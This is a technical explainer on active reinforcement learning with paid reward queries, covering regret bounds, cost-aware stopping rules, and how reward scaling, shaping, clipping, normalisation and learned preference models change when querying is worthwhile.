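To measure regret, Badanidiyuru and colleagues use a simpler problem in which the limits need to hold only on average. Its multipliers are prices for each resource, and its best solution never needs more arms than there are resources, counting time as one. One of their algorithms learns these prices by adjusting them according to how much of each resource it uses. In each round, it chooses the arm with the highest ratio of reward to resource cost, using optimistic estimates of both. An algorithm in *Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case* (2020) instead solves an optimistic version of the simpler problem in every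 round and achieves the same worst-case regret rate.

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

√(m × OPT) + OPT × √(m/B),

where m is the number of arms, B is the smallest budget and OPT is the expected reward of the best policy that knows all the averages. No algorithm can do better in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors. With 4 arms, a budget of 400 and an OPT of 1,000, the expression equals about 163, or 16% of OPT. If the budget, the horizon and OPT are all 100 times larger, it equals about 1,632, or 1.6%.

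The same expression bounds the gap between the best rewards achievable under hard budgets and under average budgets. The algorithm obeys hard budgets, and its reward is within this amount of the best achievable when budgets must hold only on average, so the best policy under hard budgets must be at least as close. The gap is therefore a small share of the reward when budgets are large compared with the number of arms. With 4 arms and a budget of 4, the expression exceeds OPT and gives no useful bound.

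These results don't apply directly to reward queries, because an agent in this model sees the reward of every action it takes. In active reinforcement learning, an agent that sets its price too high may never request the labels that would reveal the mistake. The closest result is the bound by Efroni and colleagues for agents that see only the rewards they query. Its extra regret of T√(A/B) has the same form as the second term above, so it also becomes a smaller share of the total reward as the budget grows relative to the number of actions.

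## How the size of the cost changes when an agent queries

As the earlier comparison of policies at two prices showed, an optimal agent never makes more queries on average when the price rises. The same comparison also limits how much task reward the agent gives up. If it earns R with N queries at price c, and R′ with N′ queries at a higher price c′, rearranging the two inequalities from that proof gives

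c(E[N] − E[N′]) ≤ E[R] − E[R′] ≤ c′(E[N] − E[N′]).

In the earlier example with five separate tasks, the agent requests four labels when each costs 1.5 and two when each costs 3.5. By requesting two fewer labels, it gives up 5 units of task reward, which lies between the limits of 1.5 × 2 = 3 and 3.5 × 2 = 7.

Raising the per-query cost c can't increase the number of queries, but it can increase the total query cost. In the two-episode example, the agent makes 2(1 − c) queries on average, so the average total cost is 2c(1 − c). This is 0.375 at c = 0.25, 0.5 at c = 0.5, and 0.375 again at c = 0.75.

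A higher query cost can also increase the number of queries about a particular action. In the two-box example, raising the cost from 1 to 2 makes the agent open the steady box every time instead of 90% of the time, although it stops opening the risky one.

### The worst-case number of labels

The earlier results for fixed budgets also show how quickly the number of queries should fall as the cost per query rises. With K actions and B labels over T steps, the worst-case regret is of order T√(K/B). According to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), an agent can achieve this rate by querying at random with probability B/T at each step, so careful timing can improve the worst case by at most a constant factor.

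If each label costs c, the total regret is roughly

cB + T√(K/B).

More labels increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives c = T√K/(2B^(3/2)), so the best number of labels is

B* = (T√K / 2c)^(2/3).

At this point the second term is twice the first. The total is therefore 3cB*, or about 1.9 × (cK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The table shows the results for 10,000 steps and four actions.

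| Cost per query | Best number of labels | Total query cost | Task reward lost | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 2,154 | 215 | 431 | 646 |
| 1 | 464 | 464 | 928 | 1,392 |
| 8 | 116 | 928 | 1,857 | 2,785 |
| 64 | 29 | 1,857 | 3,713 | 5,570 |

The numbers are rough because the formula leaves out a constant factor, but the proportions don't depend on that factor. Multiplying the cost by eight divides the number of labels by four and doubles the total regret. Multiplying the horizon by eight multiplies the number of labels by only four, so the share of steps the agent labels falls by half. At a cost of 1, it falls from 4.6% of 10,000 steps to 2.3% of 80,000.

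At a cost of 0.01, the agent gets a label at every step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. This happens whenever c is below about half of √(K/T). At a cost of about 370, the formula gives nine labels and a total regret of 10,000, which is the most an agent can lose over 10,000 steps if average rewards lie between 0 and 1. Above that cost, the bound is no better than for an agent that never queries.

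With free labels, the worst-case regret is of order √(KT), or 200 in this example. Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference between √T and T^(2/3) to the cost of telling two similar actions apart. If the two actions' average rewards differ by Δ, the agent needs roughly 1/Δ² labels to find out which is better. With free labels, each try of the worse action loses only Δ, so the agent loses about 1/Δ² × Δ = 1/Δ while finding out. With paid labels, finding out costs at least c/Δ². An agent that doesn't find out may lose Δ at every step, or TΔ in total.

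The hardest gap is the one at which the loss from finding out which action is better equals the loss from not knowing. With free labels, this gap is 1/√T and the loss is √T. With paid labels, the gap is (c/T)^(1/3) and the loss is c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For T = 10,000 steps and a cost of c = 1 per label, the hardest gap is about 0.046 and the loss is 464, compared with 0.01 and 100 when labels are free.

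Schur and colleagues use the same balance to prove that no algorithm can avoid this loss on every bandit. For K independent actions with equal costs, their lower bound grows with (cK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and one of their algorithms matches it. An earlier guarantee by Tucker and colleagues (2023) grew with K^(2/3), which for 64 actions is a factor of 16 instead of 4.

The T^(2/3) rate also applies when the agent can buy labels for actions it didn't take. For that model, Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, prove a bound of

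(cK log K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + √(T log K),

leaving out constants. The second term is what remains when labels are free. With 10,000 steps and four actions, the first term is about 820 and the second about 120 at a cost of 1, and they are equal at a cost of about 0.003.

The problem is harder when rewards depend on the agent's circumstances. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) describes those circumstances with d numbers, such as a user's age and past purchases. Its worst-case bound replaces K with K × d, so using eight numbers instead of one doubles the bound.

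### When one action is clearly better

Many bandits have larger gaps between actions than the worst case. Schur and colleagues measure the difficulty of ruling out an action by (Δ + c)/Δ², where Δ is the gap between its average reward and that of the best action. The agent needs about 1/Δ² labels, and each one costs c plus the reward Δ that the agent loses by taking the action. The best action adds c/Δ² to the total difficulty, where Δ is now the gap to the runner-up. In an ordinary bandit this term is zero because the agent loses nothing by taking the best action, but here each label it uses to confirm its choice costs c.

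For any fixed bandit with independent actions, regret grows with the sum of these terms times log T. Schur and colleagues prove that no algorithm with low regret on every bandit can do better in the long run, and that one of their own algorithms matches this limit up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Suppose an agent has four actions, and three of them fall short of the best by 0.2. Each of the three contributes 5 to the sum if labels are free, 30 if a label costs 1 and 205 if it costs 8. The best action contributes 0, 25 and 200, so the sums are 15, 115 and 815. Raising the cost from 1 to 8 therefore multiplies the regret here by about seven, whereas it only doubles the worst-case regret. The number of labels the agent needs depends on the gaps, so it still has to buy about as many at the higher price. In the worst case, it can respond to the higher price by buying fewer.

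A longer horizon, by contrast, does much less harm when the gaps are clear. Going from 10,000 steps to a million multiplies log T by 1.5 and T^(2/3) by about 22. The two results are compatible because the worst-case bandit changes with the horizon. A long enough horizon makes finding the best action worthwhile for any fixed gap, but at every horizon some bandits have gaps too small to justify the search.

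The guarantee for clear gaps therefore holds only if the horizon is long enough. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the required horizon is proportional to the cost and to 1/Δ³, where Δ is the smallest gap, so halving Δ makes the required horizon eight times as long.

This condition explains how the price per query affects the decision to query. Suppose two actions differ by 0.07 in reward and the agent has 10,000 steps. If it never learns which is better, it could lose 700 in reward. Finding out costs about 1/0.07² ≈ 204 at a price of 1, but about 8/0.07² ≈ 1,633 at a price of 8. The agent should therefore find out at the lower price and guess at the higher one.

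The query cost also affects which action the agent should label. With a gap of 0.2 and a query cost of 0.01, labelling the worse action costs 0.21, or 21 times as much as labelling the better one, so the agent has a strong reason to label the action that looks best. At a query cost of 8, the two labels cost 8.2 and 8, and the agent should choose whichever is more informative. Krueger and colleagues point out that at high query costs the problem becomes identifying the best action, because the reward lost during testing hardly matters.

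### Actions with different query costs

Some actions cost more to judge than others. Schur and colleagues give the example of evaluating an AI system's answers, where an expert can easily check a short factual reply but may need considerable effort to check a long mathematical derivation or legal argument.

If the actions are independent, the sum of their query costs replaces cK in the formula for worst-case regret. With 50 actions that each have a query cost of 1, raising one action's cost to 50 increases the sum from 50 to 99, but the worst-case regret rises by only 26%. An algorithm that treated every query as costing 50 would have a bound almost four times as high as the original.

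Schur and colleagues also define a measure of difficulty, Γ, for the case described earlier, where cheap labels on similar actions help the agent learn about an expensive one. For each price, they consider all the actions whose labels cost at least that much and calculate how much information labels on those actions could provide. They then add up the results over all prices. With a low price c₁ and a high price c₂, this gives

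Γ = c₁ × (information from all actions) + (c₂ − c₁) × (information from the expensive actions).

Suppose the prices are 1 and 10, and labels on all the actions could provide 20 units of information. If the expensive actions could provide only 2 units, Γ is 20 + 9 × 2 = 38. If they could provide 15 units, Γ is 20 + 9 × 15 = 155. The worst-case bound grows with the cube root of Γ, so it is about 37% lower in the first case.

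In one of Schur and colleagues' examples, the high price can rise without limit while Γ stays below a constant. But the example assumes that the rewards of the expensive actions are almost known in advance, and that the remaining uncertainty shrinks as the price rises. It therefore shows only that expensive labels do little harm where there is little to learn, not that cheap labels can always replace them. Schur and colleagues leave open whether Γ gives the best possible bound when actions are related.

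Their algorithm C3-GP uses the costs both to choose labels and to decide when to stop. After some initial labels to reduce its uncertainty, it repeats these steps:

1. It finds the incumbent, the action with the highest reward that it can almost guarantee.
2. For every other action, it calculates the most by which that action could plausibly beat the incumbent.
3. It multiplies this advantage by √((a + c)/(m + c)), where a measures the uncertainty in the comparison and m is the most reward the agent could lose by taking the action.
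4. If the highest result reaches a threshold, it labels either that action or the incumbent. Otherwise, it stops querying and keeps the incumbent.

For example, if a is 2 and m is 1, the multiplier is 1.41 for a free label, 1.22 at a cost of 1 and 1.05 at a cost of 8. So among actions that could still be the best, a more expensive label makes an action less attractive to query. The stopping threshold grows with the cube root of Γ/T, apart from logarithmic factors, much like the hardest gap in the worst-case analysis.

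Schur and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated bandits with 50 actions and 2,000 steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Each action was a point in a square, and nearby actions had similar rewards. In one test, every label cost 1 except one, whose cost the researchers increased. In another, they used the example with a group of expensive actions. In both tests, the regret of the other methods rose with the highest cost, while C3-GP's regret stayed nearly constant.

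The comparison was somewhat unfair to the two older methods, which assume equal costs. Schur and colleagues adapted these methods by setting every action's cost to the highest cost, so the methods' regret should rise with that cost. But Schur and colleagues' own second algorithm, which uses the costs less aggressively, also did worse as the highest cost rose. It compares the incumbent only with the most promising alternative, so it may keep labelling an expensive action when a cheaper neighbour would be enough.

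As the horizon increased to about 4,000 steps, regret grew at similar rates for most methods, but faster for a method that fixes its amount of exploration in advance. In a test with power plant data, where labels for 16 actions had random costs between 1 and 5, both new algorithms did better than the older ones at every horizon, and C3-GP did best.

### Ranking queries by value per unit of cost

The earlier rule divides each query's value by its cost and chooses the query with the highest ratio. Multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change the order of the ratios, so the overall level of costs doesn't affect the choice, even when queries have different costs.

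Suppose an agent can make one of two queries. Query 1 is worth 3 and costs 1, while query 2 is worth 10 and costs 5. Their ratios of value to cost are 3 and 2, so the agent chooses query 1. The table shows each query's value minus its cost when all costs change together.

| Costs multiplied by | Query 1, value minus cost | Query 2, value minus cost | Best choice | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
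| 1 | 2 | 5 | Query 2 | Query 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Query 1 | Query 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −10 | Neither | Query 1 |

An agent can avoid the mistake in the last row by refusing any query with a ratio below 1, the stopping rule that Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse. Under this rule, the level of costs affects when the agent stops but not which queries it chooses before then, so it still makes the wrong choice in the first row.

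Ranking queries by their ratio of value to cost can do much more damage when the budget is fixed. Xie and colleagues (2024) cite a result by Astudillo and colleagues (2021) that this ranking can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy because it spends too much on low-cost tests of little value. Suppose an agent has a budget of 60. It can make one query that is worth 100 and costs 60, or up to ten that are worth 0.2 each and cost 0.1 each. The low-cost queries have a ratio of 2 and the expensive one has a ratio of 1.67, so the agent makes all ten low-cost queries first. It gains 2 in total and has 59 left, too little for the query worth 100.

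The index rule for Pandora's boxes does respond to the level of costs. When a test is very cheap, its index is approximately

μ + σ√(2 log(σ/c)),

where μ is the expected result, σ is the uncertainty about it and c is the cost of the test after conversion into reward. If σ is 1, the multiplier on uncertainty is about 3.0 at a cost of 0.01 and 4.3 at a cost of 0.0001. Lower costs therefore make the agent more willing to test uncertain options, as well as to continue testing.

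Despite these weaknesses, ranking by ratio can work well in practice with a suitable stopping rule. In their 2026 paper, Xie and colleagues compared it with the index rule for tuning a neural network's settings on 35 datasets. They multiplied computing time by 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ to convert it into units of prediction error. With the same stopping rule, ranking by ratio had lower average regret at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, and the index rule had lower average regret at 10⁻⁵.

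Dividing estimated reward by query cost doesn't help an agent that never stops querying. Schur and colleagues tested a method that labelled every step and chose the action with the highest ratio of optimistically estimated reward to query cost. Over 2,000 steps, at a cost of 1 per label, it would spend 2,000 on queries alone. Its regret was so high that they left it out of their main charts to keep the differences between the other methods visible.

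### Stopping rules that respond to the price

Krueger and colleagues designed a stopping rule called the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates how many labels in a row the agent would need before the second-best action looked as good as the best, then multiplies that number by the query cost c. The agent continues querying only if the result is below a chosen multiple of the regret it should expect from committing immediately to the best-looking action.

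Suppose the agent would need 20 labels to change its decision and expects a regret of 300 if it commits now. With a multiple of 1, it keeps querying if each label costs 2, because 20 labels would cost 40, which is less than 300. If each label costs 50, the total would be 1,000, so it stops.

Krueger and colleagues tested the rule at these two costs, 2 and 50, on bandits with 10,000 steps. They compared it with three alternatives. The first estimated the value of several labels together. The second ignored the query cost and stopped querying when the underlying bandit algorithm considered only one action worth choosing. The third also ignored the cost and queried at step t with probability 1/t. It makes about 9.8 queries on average over 10,000 steps, so its total query cost is about 20 when each query costs 2 and about 490 when each costs 50.

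The new rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across the two costs. In another test with six actions and a cost of 2, it did slightly better on average than stopping at a fixed time. It was also less sensitive to its chosen multiple than the fixed-time method was to its stopping time, which matters because nobody knows the best stopping time in advance.

For problems with several states, Krueger and colleagues used a formula to set the number of queries for each action in each state:

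N = k × E × VOI / c,

where E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the estimated value per episode of knowing that reward exactly, and k controls how eager the agent is to query. With 4,096 episodes left, a VOI of 0.01 and k = 1, the agent makes about 41 queries at a cost of 1 and 4 at a cost of 10. Unlike a ranking by ratio, this formula uses the level of costs.

But Krueger and colleagues used k = 1 in their experiments, which makes N the earlier limit on expected queries, EVPI/c, applied to a single reward. That limit is often far too high, which may explain why agents using the formula queried too much in the chain environment, even though they earned more task reward than the other agents. The researchers suggest that a smaller k might help.

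The experiments used query costs of 1 and 10. In the chain environment, at a cost of 10, an agent that never queried did remarkably well. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic prior over rewards. It describes the experiments as limited in scope, so the results are better evidence that the best querying rule depends on the cost and the environment than that any particular rule is best.

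### Horizons too short to recover the cost

In the two-armed bandit that Schulze and Evans tested, a single label recovers its cost only if the horizon is long enough. The agent's prior gives each arm an expected reward of 0.5, and one label moves the labelled arm's expected reward to 0.75 or 0.25. The agent repeats the arm in the first case and switches to the other arm in the second, so its expected reward is 0.625 per remaining trial instead of 0.5. With T trials in total, one label is worth (T − 1)/8, which must be at least the query cost.

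At their query cost of 0.5, a single label is therefore worth its cost if there are more than five trials. At a cost of 1, it is worth it only with more than nine trials, and at a cost of 2, only with more than 17.

In practice, the planning algorithm needed a longer horizon before it queried well. Schulze and Evans varied the number of trials up to 40 and averaged 100 runs for each horizon. Their planner was close to optimal with more than 15 trials but did worse with fewer. With 15 trials, one label is worth 1.75, but after 100,000 simulations of the future the planner still incorrectly rated not querying as better. A query is worth its cost only if the agent uses the answer well, and most simulated futures contained poor choices.

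An older planner undervalued labels even more. With 30 trials, a single label is worth about 3.6, or seven times its cost, but the planner almost never queried. With 50 trials, it queried with low probability, while an optimal agent would always query at the first few steps. Such a planner acts as if the cost were much higher than it is, so a designer who sees few queries can't conclude that the cost is too high.

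A longer horizon also makes planning harder, as the earlier results for Late Fork showed. The effect was larger in a ten-state version of Early Fork. When the number of episodes increased from 30 to 50 (250 steps), the share of the maximum reward earned by Schulze and Evans's planner fell from 79% to 66%, while the share earned by the simple rule of querying every action on its first few visits rose from 79% to 86%.

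### Costs so high that the search stops at once

An agent has no reason to run a test that costs at least as much as the most it could gain. In their 2026 paper, Xie and colleagues prove this for a search that must begin with one test. If every result lies between a and b, no later result can improve on the first by more than b − a. When each test costs at least that much, further testing can at best break even, so stopping after the first test is optimal. For success rates, which lie between 0 and 1, this holds when each test costs at least 1.

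The search often ends early even at much lower costs, because the expected improvement is usually far smaller than the largest possible one. Xie and colleagues tested a search among 32,768 neural network designs, multiplying the computing time by 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ to convert it into units of error. At 10⁻⁴, the search stopped after only a few tests. They used 10⁻⁵ for their main comparison to avoid stopping that early or making the cost of tests negligible.

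Simulations with a single setting to choose multiplied the costs by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. At 0.001, stopping after the initial tests gave an average regret of about 0.69, so much higher than the other rules that the chart omits it. The proposed cost-aware stopping rule was competitive at all three multipliers and did especially well at 0.1, where unnecessary tests do the most harm.

A rule that accounts for cost doesn't always perform best. At 10⁻⁵, two simple rules that ignore cost had lower average regret on two of the three image datasets used to compare network designs. One of them stops after five tests in a row without improvement.

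The 35 datasets from the earlier comparison suggest one reason. The program chose its tests using the error on one set of examples, but Xie and colleagues judged the final result on another set. With the index rule and a multiplier of 10⁻⁴, the cost-aware rule was among the best three of seven stopping rules on 21 datasets. On those, an average of 84% of the 20 best settings on the first set were also among the 20 best on the second. On the other 14 datasets, the average was 36%. This mismatch would affect any rule that weighs improvement against cost, because the program can keep testing to get an improvement on the first set that doesn't carry over to the second. Xie and colleagues don't claim that it caused the poorer results.

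## What a unit of reward measures

A query cost of 1 is high if the task rewards are around 0.1 and negligible if they are around 1,000. But the scale of the rewards is often arbitrary. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are optimal, so the scale makes no difference to an ordinary agent.

An agent that pays for labels does. Suppose a designer multiplies every task reward by k and leaves the query cost at c. If R is the original task reward and N the number of queries, the score becomes

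kR − cN = k × (R − (c/k) × N).

The k outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so the agent behaves as if the rewards were unchanged and the query cost had fallen to c/k. In the example with 21 steps, the one useful label was worth 5, so an agent with a query cost of 8 never queried. With rewards ten times larger, the label is worth 50 and the agent requests it. The designer has to raise c to 80 to restore the original behaviour.

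In the worst-case model, the number of queries is proportional to c^(−2/3), so making rewards ten times larger while keeping c the same multiplies the number of queries by 10^(2/3), or about 4.6.

Whether the designer should adjust c depends on why the rewards changed. If they were converted from pounds to pence, the task is the same and c should also be 100 times larger. But if a treatment turns out to affect ten times as many patients, the stakes are higher, so c should stay the same and the extra queries are justified.

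### Which changes to the rewards affect querying

Designers often alter rewards to make learning easier. The table shows the effects on an ideal agent when c stays the same.

| Change to the task rewards | Best task policy | Best querying |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | Same | Can change |
| Add a constant per step, run length fixed | Same | Same |
| Add a constant per step, agent controls run length | Can change | Can change |
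| Potential-based shaping | Same | Same |
| Clip to a fixed range | Can change | Can change |
| Divide by a running estimate of their size | Can change | Can change |
| Normalise only inside the learning algorithm | Same | Same |

Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if every episode has the same fixed length, because every policy's total rises by the same amount, but it can change the agent's behavior if the agent can end an episode early. Suppose that in each episode the agent can either quit at once, for a reward of 0, or take one step whose reward is always 1 or always −1, with equal prior probability. A label is worth 0.5 for each later episode, because the agent can use it to decide whether to quit. If the designer adds 2 to every step, the step gives either 3 or 1, while quitting still gives 0. Taking the step is then better in both cases, so the label is worthless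 and the agent never queries.

Potential-based shaping gives the agent hints about its progress without changing the task. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent passes through states with potentials of 0, 3, 5 and 0. The additions are 3, 2 and −5, which sum to zero. On any route, the potentials in between cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping preserves the optimal policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that no policy can increase its shaped total by cycling through the same states.

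*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential has to be zero wherever an episode can end. If one ending had a potential of 5 and another had 0, the agent would gain an extra 5 by choosing the first. A label that should make the agent switch to the second might then have no effect.

The 1999 theorem is about the best policy for a known task, whereas querying matters only while the agent is learning. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extend the theorem to learning agents by adding everything the agent has observed to the state. They prove that potential-based shaping leaves the best way of learning unchanged, provided the shaping gives the agent no new information. Schulze and Evans had shown that active reinforcement learning fits the same model, with the choice of whether to query as part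 of each action, so the result also covers querying.

Other kinds of bonus lack this guarantee. A bonus of 0.5 per query, for example, would cancel a query cost of 0.5. Lidayan and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an agent that learns how to explore bandits and observes rewards for free. Each bandit has two arms, which give a reward with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the agent gets 10 tries. When the researchers gave the agent a bonus based on how many times it had pulled the first arm to give a reward, it learned to stick with that arm even if it was the worse one. When they used the same count as a potential, the agent learned faster than without shaping and still reached the best strategy.

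### Clipping and normalisation

Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, so it maximised how often it scored instead of how many points it earned. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which DQN counted as 1 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*).

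Clipping can remove the value of a label. Suppose a known action gives 10 points and an unknown one gives either 1,600 or nothing. After clipping, the known action gives 1 and the unknown one gives at most 1, so no label can make the unknown action look better. Clipping can also distort the query cost. If the program subtracts a cost of 50 points before clipping, a query on a reward of 1,600 doesn't change the clipped reward, because 1,550 also becomes 1. If it subtracts the 50 after clipping, a single query cancels 50 of the largest possible rewards.

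Designers clip or normalise rewards because practical algorithms, unlike ideal agents, are sensitive to scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested a standard algorithm on Catch, a simple game. The algorithm scored about 0.99 with the original rewards and about 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times larger, although the best policy was the same.

A common remedy is to divide each reward by a running estimate of how much rewards vary. If the query cost stays at 0.5 in the normalised units, it equals 0.5 units of task reward when the estimate is 1, but 10 units if the estimate rises to 20 during training. Subtracting the cost before dividing doesn't solve the problem, because the cost comes earlier than the benefit and the two can be divided by different estimates. Suppose the agent incurs a query cost of 0.5 while the estimate is 1, and the label earns it 5 units of task reward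 after the estimate has reached 20. The program records a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of only 0.25, even though the benefit was ten times the cost before normalisation.

Pop-Art, the method van Hasselt and colleagues propose, avoids this by normalising only inside the learning algorithm. Whenever it changes the scale, it adjusts the last layer of the neural network to keep the predictions in original units the same. For example, if the scale changes from 10 to 20, an internal prediction of 4 becomes 2, and both represent a reward of 40. In the Catch experiment, Pop-Art raised the score with the enlarged rewards from 0.002 to 0.996. It didn't help when the rewards were 1,000 times smaller than the originals.

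Some methods for training language models normalise scores within a group of attempts at the same task. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide differences in the size of rewards. With two attempts, total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2: −0.71 for the worse attempt and 0.71 for the better one. The same would happen to a query cost. If both attempts succeed but only one makes a query, that attempt gets −0.71 whether the query cost 0.01 or 0.9. In larger groups the size of the cost has some effect, but only relative to the spread of scores in the group.

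Liu and colleagues instead normalise each kind of reward separately and then multiply it by a weight. If a designer treated the query cost as one of these rewards, normalisation would cancel any change in c, and only the weight would matter. Changing the weight can also have little effect on behaviour. In one experiment, a model earned one reward for answering mathematics problems correctly and another for keeping its answers short. Lowering the weight on shortness from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a difficult test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shortness reward being much easier to earn.

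### Paying now and benefiting later

A query recovers its cost only if enough steps remain to use the label. The label in the 21-step example adds an expected 0.25 to each remaining step, so a cost of 5 is too high in a run of 11 steps and trivial in a run of 1,001. A designer should therefore count all the decisions that will use the label, including those after training. In the worst-case model, making the horizon ten times longer multiplies the number of queries by 4.6, as does making the rewards ten times larger.

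Query costs from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. Krueger and colleagues used a cost of 50 in bandits with 10,000 steps, and Schulze and Evans used a cost of 0.5 in bandits with up to 40 steps. Each reward was 0 or 1 in both. The cost of 50 was 0.5% of the largest possible total reward, while the cost of 0.5 was at least 1.25%.

Discounting acts much like shortening the horizon. If the 21-step example continued forever and each step counted γ times as much as the one before, a label at the first step would be worth 0.25 × γ/(1 − γ). This is 2.25 for γ = 0.9 and 24.75 for γ = 0.99. If a query costs 5, only the agent with γ = 0.99 should query.

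The designer also has to decide whether to discount the query costs. Krueger and colleagues discount them at the same rate as the rewards. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that incur a cost to observe states, and defines the score as discounted rewards minus the undiscounted sum of the costs. The two definitions weight the cost of later queries differently. With γ = 0.99, a discounted amount counts for about 37% of its initial value after 100 steps. If a new question of the same kind arises then, its label counts for about 9.1 instead of 24.75. If a query costs 10, an agent that discounts both rewards and costs compares 9.1 with 3.7 and queries, while an agent that discounts only the rewards compares 9.1 with 10 and doesn't.

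If γ represents the chance that the task continues for another step, the designer should discount both rewards and query costs, because a task that has ended needs no more queries. Discounting only the rewards makes later queries more expensive relative to the rewards earned at the same time, even if the expert always charges the same amount.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

A reward model trained on human comparisons has its own unit. Most such models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

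1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. A difference of 1 means that people choose the better answer about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Only differences matter, so, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, the data leave the zero point undetermined.

The unit comes from an assumption about human error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model by setting the scale of the random noise in people's judgements to 1. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that larger rewards with proportionally more noise would produce the same choices. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses the chess rating scale instead, on which a difference of 1 in the formula above becomes about 174 points. It warns that ratings from separate sets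 of comparisons can't simply be subtracted.

Suppose careful evaluators choose the better of two answers 95% of the time, while hurried evaluators choose it 73% of the time. A reward model fitted to the careful evaluators' choices gives a reward difference of about 2.9, and one fitted to the hurried evaluators' choices gives 1.0. If a query costing 2 would let the agent replace the worse answer with the better one, the query is worth making under the first model but not under the second, even though the user benefits equally in both cases.

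*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what unlimited data of different kinds could reveal about rewards. Noisy comparisons between all possible pieces of behaviour determine the rewards completely, including their scale, if the errors follow the Bradley–Terry pattern exactly and the noise level is known. If the designer assumes the wrong noise level, every reward is wrong by the same factor. Error-free comparisons reveal less, because they show only which behaviour is better. Choices between gambles show how large one difference in reward is relative to another, but not the overall scale.

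Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data, with the notable exception of error-free comparisons, are good enough for computing the best policy in the environment where the data were collected. But a reward function that is good enough for that purpose may still have the wrong scale, which would make it unsuitable for deciding whether to pay for a query.

Even the relative sizes of rewards may not reflect benefit. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry formula assigns both improvements the same increase in reward. An agent with this reward model would pay as much for a label that prevents a spelling error as for one that prevents an injury.

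Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay for each improvement, and collected more than 25,000 answers. On held-out examples, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response people preferred. But the amounts are hypothetical, and the researchers divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable across people. This scaling is harmless for choosing the best model, but it removes the unit of money, which anyone setting a query cost would need to restore.

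Uneven attention causes a problem that no choice of c can fix. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models each comparison as the true difference in reward multiplied by the attention the evaluator gives it. If attention is always the same, the learned rewards are a multiple of the true ones, and the designer can adjust c to match. If attention varies, the learned rewards can rank answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people choose A over B and A over C about 52% of the time, because the differences are hard to notice, but choose B over C 62% of the time. People choose the better answer more than half the time in every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry formula gives B a reward of about 0.33 and A only 0.27, with C at 0.

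Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are equally good from those that are hard because an important difference is hidden. Both produce choices close to 50–50, so a reward model assigns the two answers almost equal rewards in either case. An agent relying on such a model would treat the stakes as low and skip the query, even where a careful expert could have found a serious fault.

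### What a budget avoids

A limit on the number of queries doesn't depend on the reward scale. If a policy earns the most reward with at most B queries, it still does after the designer multiplies every reward by ten. A designer with a learned reward model can therefore set a budget without knowing what a unit of reward means. The budget doesn't correct rewards that clipping or uneven attention has distorted, so the agent may still use its queries in the wrong places.

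The program that enforces an average budget may still depend on the scale of the reward. In the five-task example with a budget of two queries, the search with a step size of 0.7 found a matching price after three changes. If every label is worth ten times as much, the same search takes 26. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes how to make such searches insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost.

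This independence from scale is also a weakness, because a fixed budget allows the same number of labels whether rewards grow because the units changed or because more is at stake. If a treatment becomes important to ten times as many patients, an agent with a fixed query cost asks for more labels, but an agent with a fixed budget doesn't.

Setting a budget also implies a judgement about what reward is worth. Allowing two queries in the five-task example has the same effect as setting a per-query cost between 3 and 4. The agent gives up the third label even if whoever set the budget was looking only at the expert's calendar and not thinking about reward.

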